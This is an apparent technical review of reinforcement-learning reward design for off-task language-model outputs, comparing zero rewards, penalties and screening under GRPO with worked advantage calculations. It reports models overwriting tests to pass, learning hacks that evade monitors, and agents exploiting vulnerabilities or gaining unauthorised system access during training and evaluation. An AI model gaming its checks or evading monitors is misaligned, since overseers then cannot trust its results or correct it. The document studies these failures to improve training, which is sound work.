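The earlier version of the coding environment gives some support for subtracting reward. With a perfect monitor that flagged only successful hacks, removing those hacks from the update let other attempts to overwrite the tests persist and become more common, and the trained models hacked 0.9% of the time. Subtracting 3.0 from the reward for flagged hacks instead kept the rate near zero. This only lowered their reward to that of honest failures, so the result favours reducing the reward over leaving the hacks out, but doesn't show that the reward has to be negative.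 The argument for going lower is that when every honest attempt in a group fails, equal rewards would leave the probability of overwriting the tests unchanged.

### What developers have said they will do

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced that it would build what it calls alignment reward models into more of its reinforcement learning, to "identify and discourage unsafe or misaligned behavior during training". It also plans to improve their coverage and sensitivity so that they stay active across different tasks and stages of training. This is the clearest recent statement from a large developer in favour of reducing the reward for off-task conduct. But OpenAI doesn't say whether such conduct will earn less than an honest failure, so the plan is compatible with either zero or negative reward.

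OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter companion to the technical report, describes graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. They reward the agent for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely when necessary.

Rewarding a safe stop can create the same order without negative rewards. Suppose a safe stop on an impossible task earns $B$ and a caught hack earns 0. A hack then earns more on average only if $(1-d)R$ is larger than $B$. With $R=1$ and a monitor that catches 90% of hacks, any $B$ above 0.1 makes stopping the better choice. The grader has to recognise which tasks are impossible, though, or the model can earn $B$ by stopping on tasks it could have solved.

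Anthropic's approach is closer to closing loopholes than to penalising their use. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) responds to incidents including three in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. In a later assessment of these incidents, Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning gets harder as models advance. It reports that it has renewed efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour, and has expanded its alignment training.

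These statements show what the two companies want to reduce, but they are weak evidence for a particular reward value. None gives a number or compares a penalty with a reward of zero.

### If training lowers the detection rate

The deterrence formula treats the detection rate $d$ as fixed, but a model's outputs can change during training in ways that make the monitor miss more off-task outputs. The penalty needed rises steeply as $d$ falls. For the model that solves 5% of its tasks, it is 0.056 at a detection rate of 90%, 0.9 at 50%, and 8.5 at 10%. A penalty that was large enough at the start of a run may therefore be far too small by the end.

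The penalty also increases the reward for evading the monitor. A hack that escapes the monitor earns $R$ more than one that is caught under the zero scheme, and $R+P$ more with a penalty. In the case where the monitor catches half the hacks, a penalty of 0.9 raises the gain from evasion from 1 to 1.9.

Wong and colleagues observed such a fall in three runs with Qwen3 235B as the judge, whose accuracy dropped by 43% over training. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in those runs, fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs, so the model had learned something that worked on more than one judge.

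They also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. The formula fits the simulated case because it treats caught and missed hacks as one behaviour with one average reward. If misses are random, a model can't make a miss more likely by changing its output. Real monitors make systematic mistakes, so a model can learn the kind of hack they miss. For that kind, $d$ is close to 0, and a penalty of any size almost never applies.

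Supporters of penalties can answer that the zero scheme has the same weakness, since evading detection already earns $R$ when a caught hack earns 0. OpenAI describes an agent whose training task was to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a vulnerability that gave it access to the hidden library and copied the answer into its submission. This earned a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour, and OpenAI identified the copying only later, while investigating the incident. Because the hack went undetected when it was rewarded, no change to the reward for caught hacks would have altered the outcome. The fall in $d$ is therefore an argument for better monitors as well as against penalties.

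Better monitors seem to help. The judges that Wong and colleagues tested had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less of it during training. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. More testing is needed to know how far this holds. Giving a judge time to reason improved one model's accuracy at the end of training but reduced another's.

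The limit that Moya and colleagues proved for monitors also applies to corrections. No correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without also reducing correct answers, because the record doesn't show which accepted answers are correct. A correction based on audits that identify hacks can make hacks less likely and correct answers more likely, provided it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's pressure towards errors.

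Better monitors only partly answer the objection, because a penalty of $P$ still adds $P$ to the gain from evading them. How much this matters depends on the detection rate. In the 5% example, if the monitor catches 90% of hacks and continues to do so, a penalty of 0.06 is enough, and it raises the gain from evasion only from 1 to 1.06. If the monitor catches 13%, the penalty must be more than 6, which multiplies the gain from evasion by about seven. A small penalty can therefore make up for the few hacks that a good monitor misses, but a large one is a poor substitute for detection.

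## The case for leaving off-task outputs out of the update

Assigning "nothing" to an off-task output can mean giving it a reward of 0 or leaving it out of the update. A reward of 0 still makes an output less likely whenever its group's average is above 0. Suppose four of eight outputs solve the task, three are honest failures and one is a hack that the monitor catches. If solutions earn 1 and everything else earns 0, the mean is 0.5 and the hack has an advantage of −0.5, the same as a failure. Screening removes the hack from the group. The mean of the other seven outputs is 0.57, so each solution has an advantage of 0.43 and each failure −0.57, and no advantage is computed for the hack.

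Wong and colleagues add screening to GRPO at the point where the system computes advantages. Let $U$ be the set of outputs in a group that the monitor doesn't flag. The system takes the mean and standard deviation from $U$ alone:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}_U}{\sigma_U + \epsilon} \quad \text{for } i \in U$$

Screening sets the policy-gradient term to zero for every flagged output. Flagged outputs still count towards the KL term, a separate part of the training objective that keeps the model close to its starting point by penalising changes in its token probabilities. Wong and colleagues include them so that the KL term stays comparable with runs that don't use screening. Because Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite the tests only during training, the KL term should discourage this hack, but only slightly, since its weight in these runs is 0.001.

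### What a mistaken flag costs

The main argument for screening is that a false positive wastes data but doesn't teach the model anything false. In the earlier example, the monitor wrongly flags one of four solutions in a group of eight, and a reward of either 0 or −1 makes that solution less likely. With screening, the update doesn't push its probability down, and the other three solutions each have an advantage of 0.57. A designer can therefore use a much more sensitive monitor, such as the low-threshold probe, despite its many false positives.

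Leaving flagged outputs out of the update works best if the monitor's mistakes are random. If the monitor always flags correct programs that contain long comments, training reinforces only correct programs without them, and the model gradually stops writing long comments.

Screening also gives the model less information about the monitor than a penalty does. Suppose the model writes two nearly identical hacks, and one includes a reassuring comment that fools the judge. A penalty lowers the reward of the hack without the comment, so the update favours the comment. Screening drops the caught hack, so the update no longer discourages hacks without the comment. But the other hack still earns full reward, so the comment can still spread. In the coding runs, screening stopped the model from shifting its internal activations to evade a probe, but brought no benefit with judges. Wong and colleagues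 recommend screening over penalties only for probes.

### Outputs that reach the length limit

Many language-model experiments with screening involve overlong outputs, a milder fault than hacking. Training systems cut off an output when it reaches a maximum number of tokens, usually before it gives a final answer. Such an output is off-task because it exceeds the designer's limit, but its reasoning may be sound.

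*DAPO* (2025) describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Its designers found that punishing truncated outputs added noise, because the model could lose reward for good reasoning that exceeded the length limit. *Part I* (2025) adds that this happens particularly early in training. *DAPO* uses overlong filtering, which removes truncated outputs from the loss. With Qwen2.5-32B, this raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30 to 36.

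*DAPO* also tests a graded penalty, which it adds to the reward for correctness. For an output of length $|y|$, the penalty is

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1 & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

The limit $L_{\max}$ is 20,480 tokens and the penalty zone $L_{\text{cache}}$ covers the last 4,096, so outputs of up to 16,384 tokens get no length penalty. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5 but still gets a much higher reward than a wrong one. Adding this penalty raised the AIME score from 38 to 41. The experiments added one technique at a time, with another change between filtering and the graded penalty, so they don't show which of the two works better.

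Whether filtering or a negative reward works better seems to depend on the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared filtering out unfinished outputs with giving them a negative reward at successive stages of training. Filtering helped when the limit was about 8,000 tokens. At about 32,000 tokens, the model did better with the negative reward, particularly on coding, and wrote shorter outputs. The limit probably matters because a short one cuts off many good solutions, while an output still unfinished after 32,000 tokens is less likely to lead to a correct answer.

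Filtering can also make the fault more common. In *UloRL* (2025), filtering caused output length to rise rapidly. A graded penalty performed about as well as treating truncated outputs as wrong answers, so *UloRL* chose the simpler option and gave truncated outputs a reward of 0. *VL Norm* (2025) tested both of *DAPO*'s methods, filtering and the graded penalty, on a small model and found that neither helped. Filtering produced the longest responses and the graded penalty the shortest.

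*EasyPPO* (2026) reports a more extreme case with PPO, a method in which a second network, the critic, supplies the baseline by learning to predict rewards. When the developers excluded truncated outputs from both networks' training, the finished outputs improved, but the share of truncated outputs approached 100%. The critic had learned to predict the average reward of finished outputs only, so the baseline no longer reflected the reward lost by failing to finish.

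Screening in GRPO has the same problem when it removes flagged outputs from the group mean. For large groups, and before division by the standard deviation, the update then raises

$$J_{\text{screen}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) \mid y \text{ is not flagged}\big]$$

A model could get a perfect score on this objective even if the monitor flagged 99% of its outputs, as long as the other 1% solved the task. The update also makes honest failures less likely but leaves out caught hacks, so some of the probability the failures lose can shift to the hacks. In a toy case where the model chooses between one solution, one failed attempt and one hack that the monitor always catches, the hack becomes more likely on average whenever the failed attempt is more likely than the solution.

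*EasyPPO* got its best and most stable results by filtering truncated outputs only from the model's own update. The critic was still trained on them, and their low rewards lowered the baseline, which gave finished outputs a positive advantage on average. A similar method could be used in GRPO by counting a flagged output in the group mean with a reward of 0 but removing its gradient. In the opening example, the mean would stay at 0.5, and the advantages of the seven unflagged outputs would add up to 0.5 instead of 0. Training would then favour staying within bounds, and a wrongly flagged solution would still not be penalised directly.

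### Empty turns in tool use

Screening worked much better in a task where the model solves mathematics problems by writing and running Python code over several turns. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) defines a void turn as one that contains neither a complete block of code nor a final answer, for example because the model stopped halfway through a program or started repeating itself. If any turn is void, the system removes the whole run from the update.

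They give two reasons for not simply treating these runs as failures. The final reward applies to every turn, so a run that starts well and then breaks down also makes its sound early turns less likely. The model can then learn to avoid using several turns at all. The other reason is that void turns often come with very unlikely tokens, which can make an update explode. For a sampled token $c$, the size of the gradient on the model's raw token scores is proportional to

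$$\rho\,|\hat{A}|\,\sqrt{1 - 2P(c) + \textstyle\sum_j P(j)^2}$$

Here $P$ gives the model's current token probabilities, and $\rho$ is the current probability of $c$ divided by its probability when the model sampled it. If that original probability was tiny, even a small increase can make $\rho$ very large. GRPO normally limits the effect of a large $\rho$, but not when the advantage is negative. A low reward for a garbled output can therefore destabilise training, and a larger penalty can worsen the instability by increasing $|\hat{A}|$.

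Training with Qwen2.5-7B gave these scores on two mathematics tests. Several runs were unstable, so the score for each alternative is the best it reached within 1,000 updates.

| Treatment | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove runs with a void turn | 50.5 | 88.4 |
| Stop at a void turn but keep the run in the update | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| Mask tokens with the highest $\rho$ | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Mask the least likely tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
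| No special treatment | 20.8 | 73.1 |

The second row is close to a zero scheme, since a run that stops at a void turn rarely earns a positive reward. The large gap between the first two rows is strong evidence for screening malformed outputs in this setting. But Xue and colleagues note that void turns may not be a useful signal in other tasks. Void turns are also unusually safe to screen because they don't help the model and rarely occur in successful runs, so training is unlikely to make them more common. Long reasoning, by contrast, often helps the model succeed, which may be why screening truncated outputs had such different results.

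### Illegal actions in games

In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) had already compared penalties for invalid actions with masking, a stricter way of keeping those actions out of training. They trained agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game. At each step, the agent had to select a unit and give it a command, but most selections were invalid because the chosen square was empty or the unit belonged to someone else.

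Masking prevents the agent from selecting an illegal action. The program replaces the action's raw score with a very large negative number, which makes its probability practically zero. If an agent gives four actions a probability of 0.25 each and one is illegal, masking raises the other three to 0.33 each. The illegal action's score gets no gradient, and Huang and Ontañón prove that the result is still a valid policy gradient for the masked agent.

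They compared masking with four rewards for an invalid action on maps of different sizes. The table shows the average total reward per game over four runs, where 40 counts as solving the task.

| Map | Reward 0 | −0.01 | −0.1 | −1 | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 30.25 | 40.00 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 40.00 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 40.00 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 40.00 |
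| 24 × 24 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 40.00 |

A random selection had a 12.5% chance of picking a valid unit on the smallest map but only about 0.3% on the largest, so agents without a mask rarely found anything to learn from. Most penalized agents learned to avoid invalid selections, but on the larger maps they almost never learned to harvest. The results support masking over both zero and negative rewards, but provide little evidence about which of those two is better when legal actions are hard to find.

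*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why agents do badly without a mask. An agent that tries to descend a staircase where there isn't one learns to avoid the action. Because the agent uses the same parameters everywhere, the action also becomes less likely in places the agent hasn't reached yet, including the one with the staircase. With $n$ actions that start out equally likely, the probability of descending at the staircase after $T$ updates is at most $e^{-K_T}/n$, where $K_T$ is the accumulated push against the action. The push occurs whenever the illegal action does worse than a legal one, even without a negative reward.

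Masking leaves the agent dependent on the mask. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, scores fell from 40 to between 17 and 34, and the agents chose many invalid actions. Zabounidis and colleagues explain that a masked agent never has to learn what makes an action legal. They trained agents to predict which actions were legal as a separate task, then used the predictions as a mask. These agents scored 43.2, compared with 43.9 for agents with the true mask.

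A language-model developer can use masking where a program can check each step in advance, for instance to enforce the format of a tool call. It is much harder to list every way code might cheat before the model writes it. Screening happens only after the output is finished, so most of the model's samples can still be hacks. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out a drawback of masking that screening shares. An invalid action contributes no gradient, so training punishes it less than a valid action that turns out badly.

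### Hacks and near-hacks that remain

Screening also gives more weight to the hacks the monitor misses. In the run_tests() example with six honest failures and ten hacks, nine of them caught, the standard subtraction of 3.0 left the hacks with a combined advantage of +1.125. Screening removes the nine caught hacks, whose negative advantages had partly offset the missed hack's positive one, and leaves the missed hack with an advantage of +2.57. If the system averages the update over the remaining outputs, the missed hack also makes up a seventh of the group instead of a sixteenth. Wong and colleagues add that heavy screening leaves more groups with no differences in reward, which reduces the effective batch size.

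Even a perfect monitor doesn't reliably prevent hacking if it flags only successful hacks, because other attempts to overwrite run_tests() stay in the update. Hacking still emerged in four of ten such runs.

The reward values make this possible. Suppose the model solves 35% of the exercises whether or not it overwrites the tests, and that its replacement tests always pass. Programs that leave the tests alone earn 3.5 when they succeed and 0.5 when they fail, for an average of 1.55. Programs that overwrite the tests earn 3.5 when they solve the exercise and are otherwise left out of the update as hacks, so those that remain average 3.5. Training therefore favours overwriting the tests, even though it never rewards a successful hack.

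Wong and colleagues respond by pairing screening with a more sensitive monitor, so that screening also removes many attempted hacks. In the coding exercises, a rule could flag any program that defines run_tests(). This would also discard some correct solutions. Screening keeps the harm from that small, but the designer would have to know which behaviour leads up to the hack.

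## When zero and a negative number have the same effect

Zero schemes and penalty schemes both keep a flagged output in the update and differ only in the reward they give it. Before using that reward, GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. In some groups, this gives a reward of −1 the same effect as 0, or −100 the same effect as −1.

### Rewards with only two values

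Suppose a designer changes every reward in a group from $R$ to $\alpha R + \beta$, where $\alpha$ is positive. The mean becomes $\alpha\bar{R} + \beta$ and the standard deviation becomes $\alpha\sigma_R$. A short proof in *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that the advantages stay the same:

$$\frac{(\alpha R_i + \beta) - (\alpha \bar{R} + \beta)}{\alpha \sigma_R} = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

The shift $\beta$ cancels in the numerator, and the scale $\alpha$ cancels between the numerator and denominator. The match is exact except for the tiny $\epsilon$ that GRPO adds to the denominator, which matters only when the rewards are almost equal.

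Doubling rewards of 1 and 0 and subtracting 1 gives rewards of 1 and −1. More generally, if correct answers earn 1 and everything else earns one lower number, GRPO makes the same update whatever that number is. For a group in which a share $\hat{p}$ of the outputs is correct, Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, give the advantages as

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\hat{p}}{\hat{p}}} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{other}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}}$$

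The reward values don't appear in either formula. If two of eight outputs are correct, those two each have an advantage of +1.73 and the other six each have −0.58. Some systems use the sample standard deviation, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{N/(N-1)}$ for $N$ outputs (*SPPO*, 2026). This makes every advantage in a group of eight about 6% smaller, but the reward values still cancel.

Giving −1 to both wrong answers and off-task outputs therefore has the same effect as giving both zero. For the same reason, the rewards of 1 and −1 that *DAPO* gives for right and wrong answers are equivalent to 1 and 0, until it adds the length penalty.

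In a starker example from *TreeRPO* (2025), rewards of 0, 0, 1, 1 and rewards of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51, 0.51 both produce advantages of −1, −1, 1, 1. *TreeRPO* treats this as a bias and divides by $\mu(1-\mu)$ instead, where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward. This makes the first group's advantages 50 times as large as the second's. But the divisor works only when the mean is between 0 and 1. If penalties bring the mean down to −1, the divisor is −2, and every advantage has the wrong sign.

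### Which algorithms preserve the difference

Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that in REINFORCE with no baseline, wrong answers don't contribute to the update when the rewards are 1 and 0. With rewards of 1 and −1, the update also lowers the probability of each wrong answer. Averaged over many samples, the two updates point in the same direction and the 1/−1 update is twice as long, but in a single step they can differ a lot. If two of eight outputs are correct, the 1/0 update uses only those two, while the 1/−1 update uses all eight.

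REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other outputs in the group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This cancels any constant added to all the rewards, but not a change in their scale. In the same group, rewards of 1 and 0 give advantages of +0.86 and −0.29, while rewards of 1 and −1 give +1.71 and −0.57. GRPO without the division behaves the same way. Doubling every advantage resembles doubling the learning rate. Common optimisers such as AdamW largely undo the doubling because they scale each step by the recent size of the gradient.

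*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a simple case in which PPO's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate. If a constant is added to every reward, it cancels out of the advantage once the critic has learned to predict the new rewards. Until then, cutting the reward for every failure from 0 to −1 makes most outputs score below the critic's estimate. A wider gap between the rewards for success and failure still produces larger advantages after the critic has adjusted, unless the system also normalises advantages across the batch, as many PPO implementations do.

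| Method | Subtracts | Divides by | Effect of changing 1/0 to 1/−1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Nothing | Nothing | Wrong answers enter the update |
| RLOO | Mean of the other outputs | Nothing | Advantages double |
| GRPO without the division | Group mean | Nothing | Advantages double |
| PPO | Critic's estimate | Nothing, or the batch's standard deviation | Temporary shift, then advantages double unless normalised |
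| GRPO | Group mean | Group's standard deviation | None |

These comparisons assume one reward per output. Adding a constant at every step shifts the total reward more for longer runs.

The cancellation can also remove an adjustment that a designer intended. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proposes multiplying each prompt's rewards by a factor that depends on the prompt. GRPO's division cancels that factor, so the paper drops the division and only subtracts the mean. *ViRA* (2026), which trains models to zoom in on parts of large images, instead divides all advantages in a batch by the same number. Multiplying every reward in the batch by the same factor still has no effect, but reward differences on one prompt keep their size relative to those on other prompts.

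### Three reward values in one group

A penalty scheme uses at least three reward values, and GRPO generally can't cancel the differences between them. For example, a group of eight outputs might contain two correct ones that earn 1, four honest failures that earn 0, and two that are off-task. The table shows the group's advantages for several off-task rewards.

| Off-task reward | Correct | Honest failure | Off-task | Gap between correct and honest failure |
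|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
| −0.5 | +1.61 | −0.23 | −1.15 | 1.84 |
| −1 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 | 1.41 |
| −5 | +0.85 | +0.43 | −1.71 | 0.43 |
| −100 | +0.59 | +0.57 | −1.73 | 0.02 |

Giving off-task outputs a reward of −1 instead of 0 more than doubles the push against them. Lowering the reward to −5 adds little to that push but cuts the difference in advantage between a correct solution and an honest failure by about 70%. At −100, the two have almost the same advantage, so the model learns mainly to avoid off-task outputs and very little about how to solve the task.

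The gap shrinks because normalisation fixes the overall size of the update. *ViRA* shows that the squared advantages average 1 in any group with unequal rewards, so a larger share for one output leaves less for the others. In the group of eight, the two off-task outputs account for 8% of the total squared advantage when they earn 0, 50% when they earn −1 and 73% when they earn −5.

Without the division, the gap in advantage between correct answers and honest failures would stay at 1 for every penalty, but a penalty of 5 would still give honest failures a positive advantage because it lowers the group's mean to −1. An honest failure that earns 0 has a positive advantage whenever the total penalties in its group exceed the total rewards.

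*CoRPO* (2025) argues that a failed output should never get a positive advantage. A failed output gets one whenever its reward is above the group's average, which is common early in training and on hard tasks. *CoRPO* discusses wrong answers that earn different scores, for instance from a judge model, rather than off-task outputs, but a large penalty for off-task outputs produces the same pattern. One remedy would be a baseline that never falls below the reward of an honest failure, so that honest failures have an advantage of at most 0.

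Under GRPO, using a large penalty to make up for a weak monitor greatly reduces what the model can learn about the task, because the penalty shrinks the gap between solving and failing. For a model that solves 5% of its tasks, deterring hacks with a probe that catches 13% of them required a penalty of about 6.3. In this group, a penalty that large would reduce the gap to 0.34, about 15% of its original value.

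*MO-GRPO* normalises each part of the reward separately and then adds the advantages, which keeps the penalty from shrinking the gap between solving and failing. If correctness and the penalty are separate parts, correct outputs in the group of eight get +2.31, honest failures 0 and off-task outputs −2.31, so the gap stays at 2.31. But normalisation also cancels the size of the penalty in every group, so −0.1 and −100 give the same result. A designer who wants a stronger or weaker penalty has to weight its advantages after normalisation.

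### When no attempt succeeds

Suppose the group has no correct outputs, only six honest failures and two off-task outputs. As before, giving the off-task outputs 0 produces no update. With any negative reward, the honest failures get an advantage of +0.58 and the off-task outputs get −1.73. There are only two reward values again, so −0.001 has the same effect as −100, as long as 0.001 is much larger than $\epsilon$.

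The clearest gain from a penalty comes when it separates outputs that would otherwise get the same reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) observed this with wrong answers and abstentions. It compared a scheme that gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else with one that gave abstentions 0. In groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, the first scheme can't favour either because both get −1. The second favours abstaining, and the share of abstentions in such groups rose throughout training. The experiment supports this reasoning, although neither behaviour was off-task.

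The six honest failures get a positive advantage of 0.58 only because they stayed on task, but the same update also reinforces whatever else they have in common. If they all use the same wrong algorithm, or all stop after a few lines, training makes that more likely too.

Normalisation can also magnify a signal that the designer meant to be small. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines agents that earn a small bonus for predicting what they will observe next. The bonus can change a run's total reward by only a limited amount, but the system normalised individual steps, in pools of up to 200 from four runs, and the bonus produced advantages with magnitudes between 5 and 9. Small penalties in all-failure groups can be magnified in the same way. Phasing in a penalty gradually doesn't help in these groups, because the first small value already has the full effect. Dividing by a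 batch-wide number, as in *ViRA*, would keep a small penalty small.

The size of a penalty can matter very little in the run_tests() exercises. Suppose one output in a group of 16 is a successful hack and the other 15 are honest failures that compile and earn 0.5.

| Subtracted from the hack | Hack's reward | Hack's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the monitor missed it | 3.5 | +3.87 |
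| 1.5 | 2.0 | +3.87 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4.0 | −0.5 | −3.87 |
| 6.0 | −2.5 | −3.87 |

Only the order of the rewards matters here. Subtracting 1.5 from the reward for a caught hack has no effect, because the hack still earns more than an honest failure. This may help explain why Wong and colleagues, who normalise advantages, found that low-weight penalties did not reduce hacking. In those runs the model learned to hack despite the penalties, without first learning to evade the monitor.

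With 3.0 subtracted, a caught hack has no effect on the update. The team's earlier post, *Steering RL Training* (2025), makes this point about the run where hacking emerged despite a monitor that was right 90% of the time. Missed hacks still had a large positive advantage.

This changes the deterrence calculation for a new hack. If a monitor catches a share $d$ of hacks, and each hack is alone in a group of $N$ outputs whose other members are honest failures, its average advantage under any real penalty is

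$$(1-d)\sqrt{N-1} - d\sqrt{N-1} = (1-2d)\sqrt{N-1}$$

Whatever the size of the penalty, training discourages the hack if the monitor catches more than half of such hacks and encourages it if the monitor catches fewer. In terms of raw rewards, a larger penalty makes up for more missed hacks. But under GRPO this works only when caught hacks share groups with missed hacks or correct solutions, which happens more often once hacking has spread.

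For a monitor that catches 90% of hacks, the average advantage in a group of 16 is −3.10 with a subtraction of 4.0, but +0.39 with a subtraction of 3.0, because then only the missed hacks count. Setting the reward slightly below that of an honest failure therefore reverses the direction of training, and lowering it further makes no difference in these groups.

The same magnification applies to false positives. An honest failure that is the only flagged output in an all-failure group of eight gets an advantage of −2.65, the lowest possible in a group of that size. Early in training, most flags may be false. *Steering RL Training* reports that Qwen3-4B hacked or attempted to hack in only 0.09% of outputs before training. At that rate, a judge that catches 67% of hacks and flags 3.5% of other outputs, as Qwen3 235B did on the coding exercises, would be wrong in more than 98% of its flags. The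 zero scheme makes no update in all-failure groups, so false positives do no harm there.

### Replacing a reward or subtracting from it

A designer can apply a penalty by replacing the flagged output's reward with a fixed number or by subtracting a fixed amount from it. Wong and colleagues use subtraction, and *Steering RL Training* describes the penalty as a term added to the reward.

The later paper's estimate of 1.25 for an honest attempt also fits subtraction. Without mistaken flags, honest attempts would average 1.55. The monitor flags 10% of them by mistake, and subtracting 3.0 from each of those lowers the average by 0.30, to 1.25. Wong and colleagues describe the deduction as falling on "correct attempts", but the average would be about 1.45 if only successful attempts lost reward, so flagged failures must lose 3.0 as well.

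The table compares this subtraction with replacing the reward by 0.5, the value of an honest failure, or by −0.5.

| Flagged output | Before the flag | 3.0 subtracted | Replaced with 0.5 | Replaced with −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful hack | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct solution, flagged by mistake | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Honest failure that compiles, flagged by mistake | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
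| Honest failure that doesn't compile, flagged by mistake | 0 | −3.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Subtracting a penalty from flagged outputs leaves a hack and a correct solution with the same reward, because the grader gave both full marks. It leaves an honest failure with a much lower reward. Replacement gives all flagged outputs the same reward, but it can raise a very low reward, as when code that doesn't compile goes from 0 to 0.5. Taking the lower of the original reward and the replacement value avoids this.

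Because subtraction treats failures more harshly, normalisation can give caught hacks a positive advantage. Suppose a group of 16 contains two caught hacks and 14 honest failures that compile, and the monitor flags one of the failures by mistake. Subtracting 3.0 from each flagged output's reward leaves that failure with −2.5 and every other output with 0.5. After normalisation, the flagged failure gets an advantage of −3.87 and the other 15 outputs get +0.26, so the update makes both hacks more likely. If flagged outputs received a replacement value of 0.5 instead, the group would cause no update.

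If the judge wrongly flags 3.5% of honest failures, independently of one another, about 43% of groups with 16 honest failures contain at least one false positive. On exercises the model can't solve, the standard subtraction would therefore often train the model to avoid whatever triggers false positives, even when the group contains no hacks.

Neither method protects a correct solution that is flagged by mistake. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that when a reward adds other terms to correctness, a correct output's reward can fall below its group's mean, giving the output a negative advantage.

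Subtracting the same penalty from the reward of every flagged output preserves the order of their rewards. If the monitor flags any program that defines run_tests(), a program that also solves the exercise still earns more than one that fails even its own tests. The model can therefore keep learning to solve exercises even when the monitor flags many of its programs. But a successful hack also still earns more than a failed one, because the grader scores it as a solution.

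If the monitor flags the whole group, subtracting 3.0 from all 16 rewards shifts them equally. GRPO cancels that shift, so the update is the same as if there were no monitor, and successful hacks keep their full advantage over failed ones. Replacing the rewards with a fixed value would make them all equal and stop the update.

This matters if a designer introduces the penalty after the model has learned to hack. In *Steering RL Training*, models trained without a monitor tried to overwrite the tests in about 93% of their outputs. At that rate, if outputs are independent, about 31% of groups of 16 would consist entirely of such attempts. Even if a monitor caught every attempt, subtracting a constant from the reward could not discourage overwriting in those groups, because every output would receive the same penalty.

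## Whether penalties stop gaming or teach models to hide it

When a monitor lowers the reward for caught hacks, a model can recover the lost reward by doing the task honestly or by producing hacks that the monitor misses. Several experiments have measured which happens. Most gave a caught hack at least as much reward as an honest failure, so they provide less evidence about negative rewards than their use of the word "penalty" suggests.

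### Subtractions that leave the hack ahead

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which the monitor makes no mistakes. The model must combine a few given numbers, using each once, into an expression that equals a target. It writes the expression in one file, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit both files, so it can cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test. The monitor is a separate program that detects cheating by checking the arithmetic against the original problem.

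The team first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which were hacks. Reinforcement learning on the test result then raised the hacking rate to over 96%. The model didn't learn to hack when the team skipped the imitation step.

The team then repeated the training and subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 for each hack. A caught hack still earned 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, while a failed attempt without a hack earned 0. Hacking fell below 20% with all three subtractions, and the larger ones worked better. The share of problems with genuine solutions recovered and kept rising.

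Subtractions this small can work because the group's average in GRPO includes correct solutions. Let $s$ be the amount subtracted from a hack, $h$ the share of hacks in the group and $c$ the share of correct solutions. The group's average reward is $c + h(1-s)$, and a hack falls below it when

$$1 - s < \frac{c}{1-h}$$

The right-hand side is the success rate among outputs that don't hack. A subtraction of 0.25 discourages hacking only in groups where this rate is above 75%. The threshold is 50% for a subtraction of 0.5 and 25% for a subtraction of 0.75. The table shows a group of eight outputs with three correct solutions, three hacks and two honest failures, ignoring the small reward for correct formatting.

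| Subtracted from each hack | Hack's reward | Hack's advantage | Correct solution's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.24 | +0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.16 | +1.12 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.52 | +1.26 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.77 | +1.29 |

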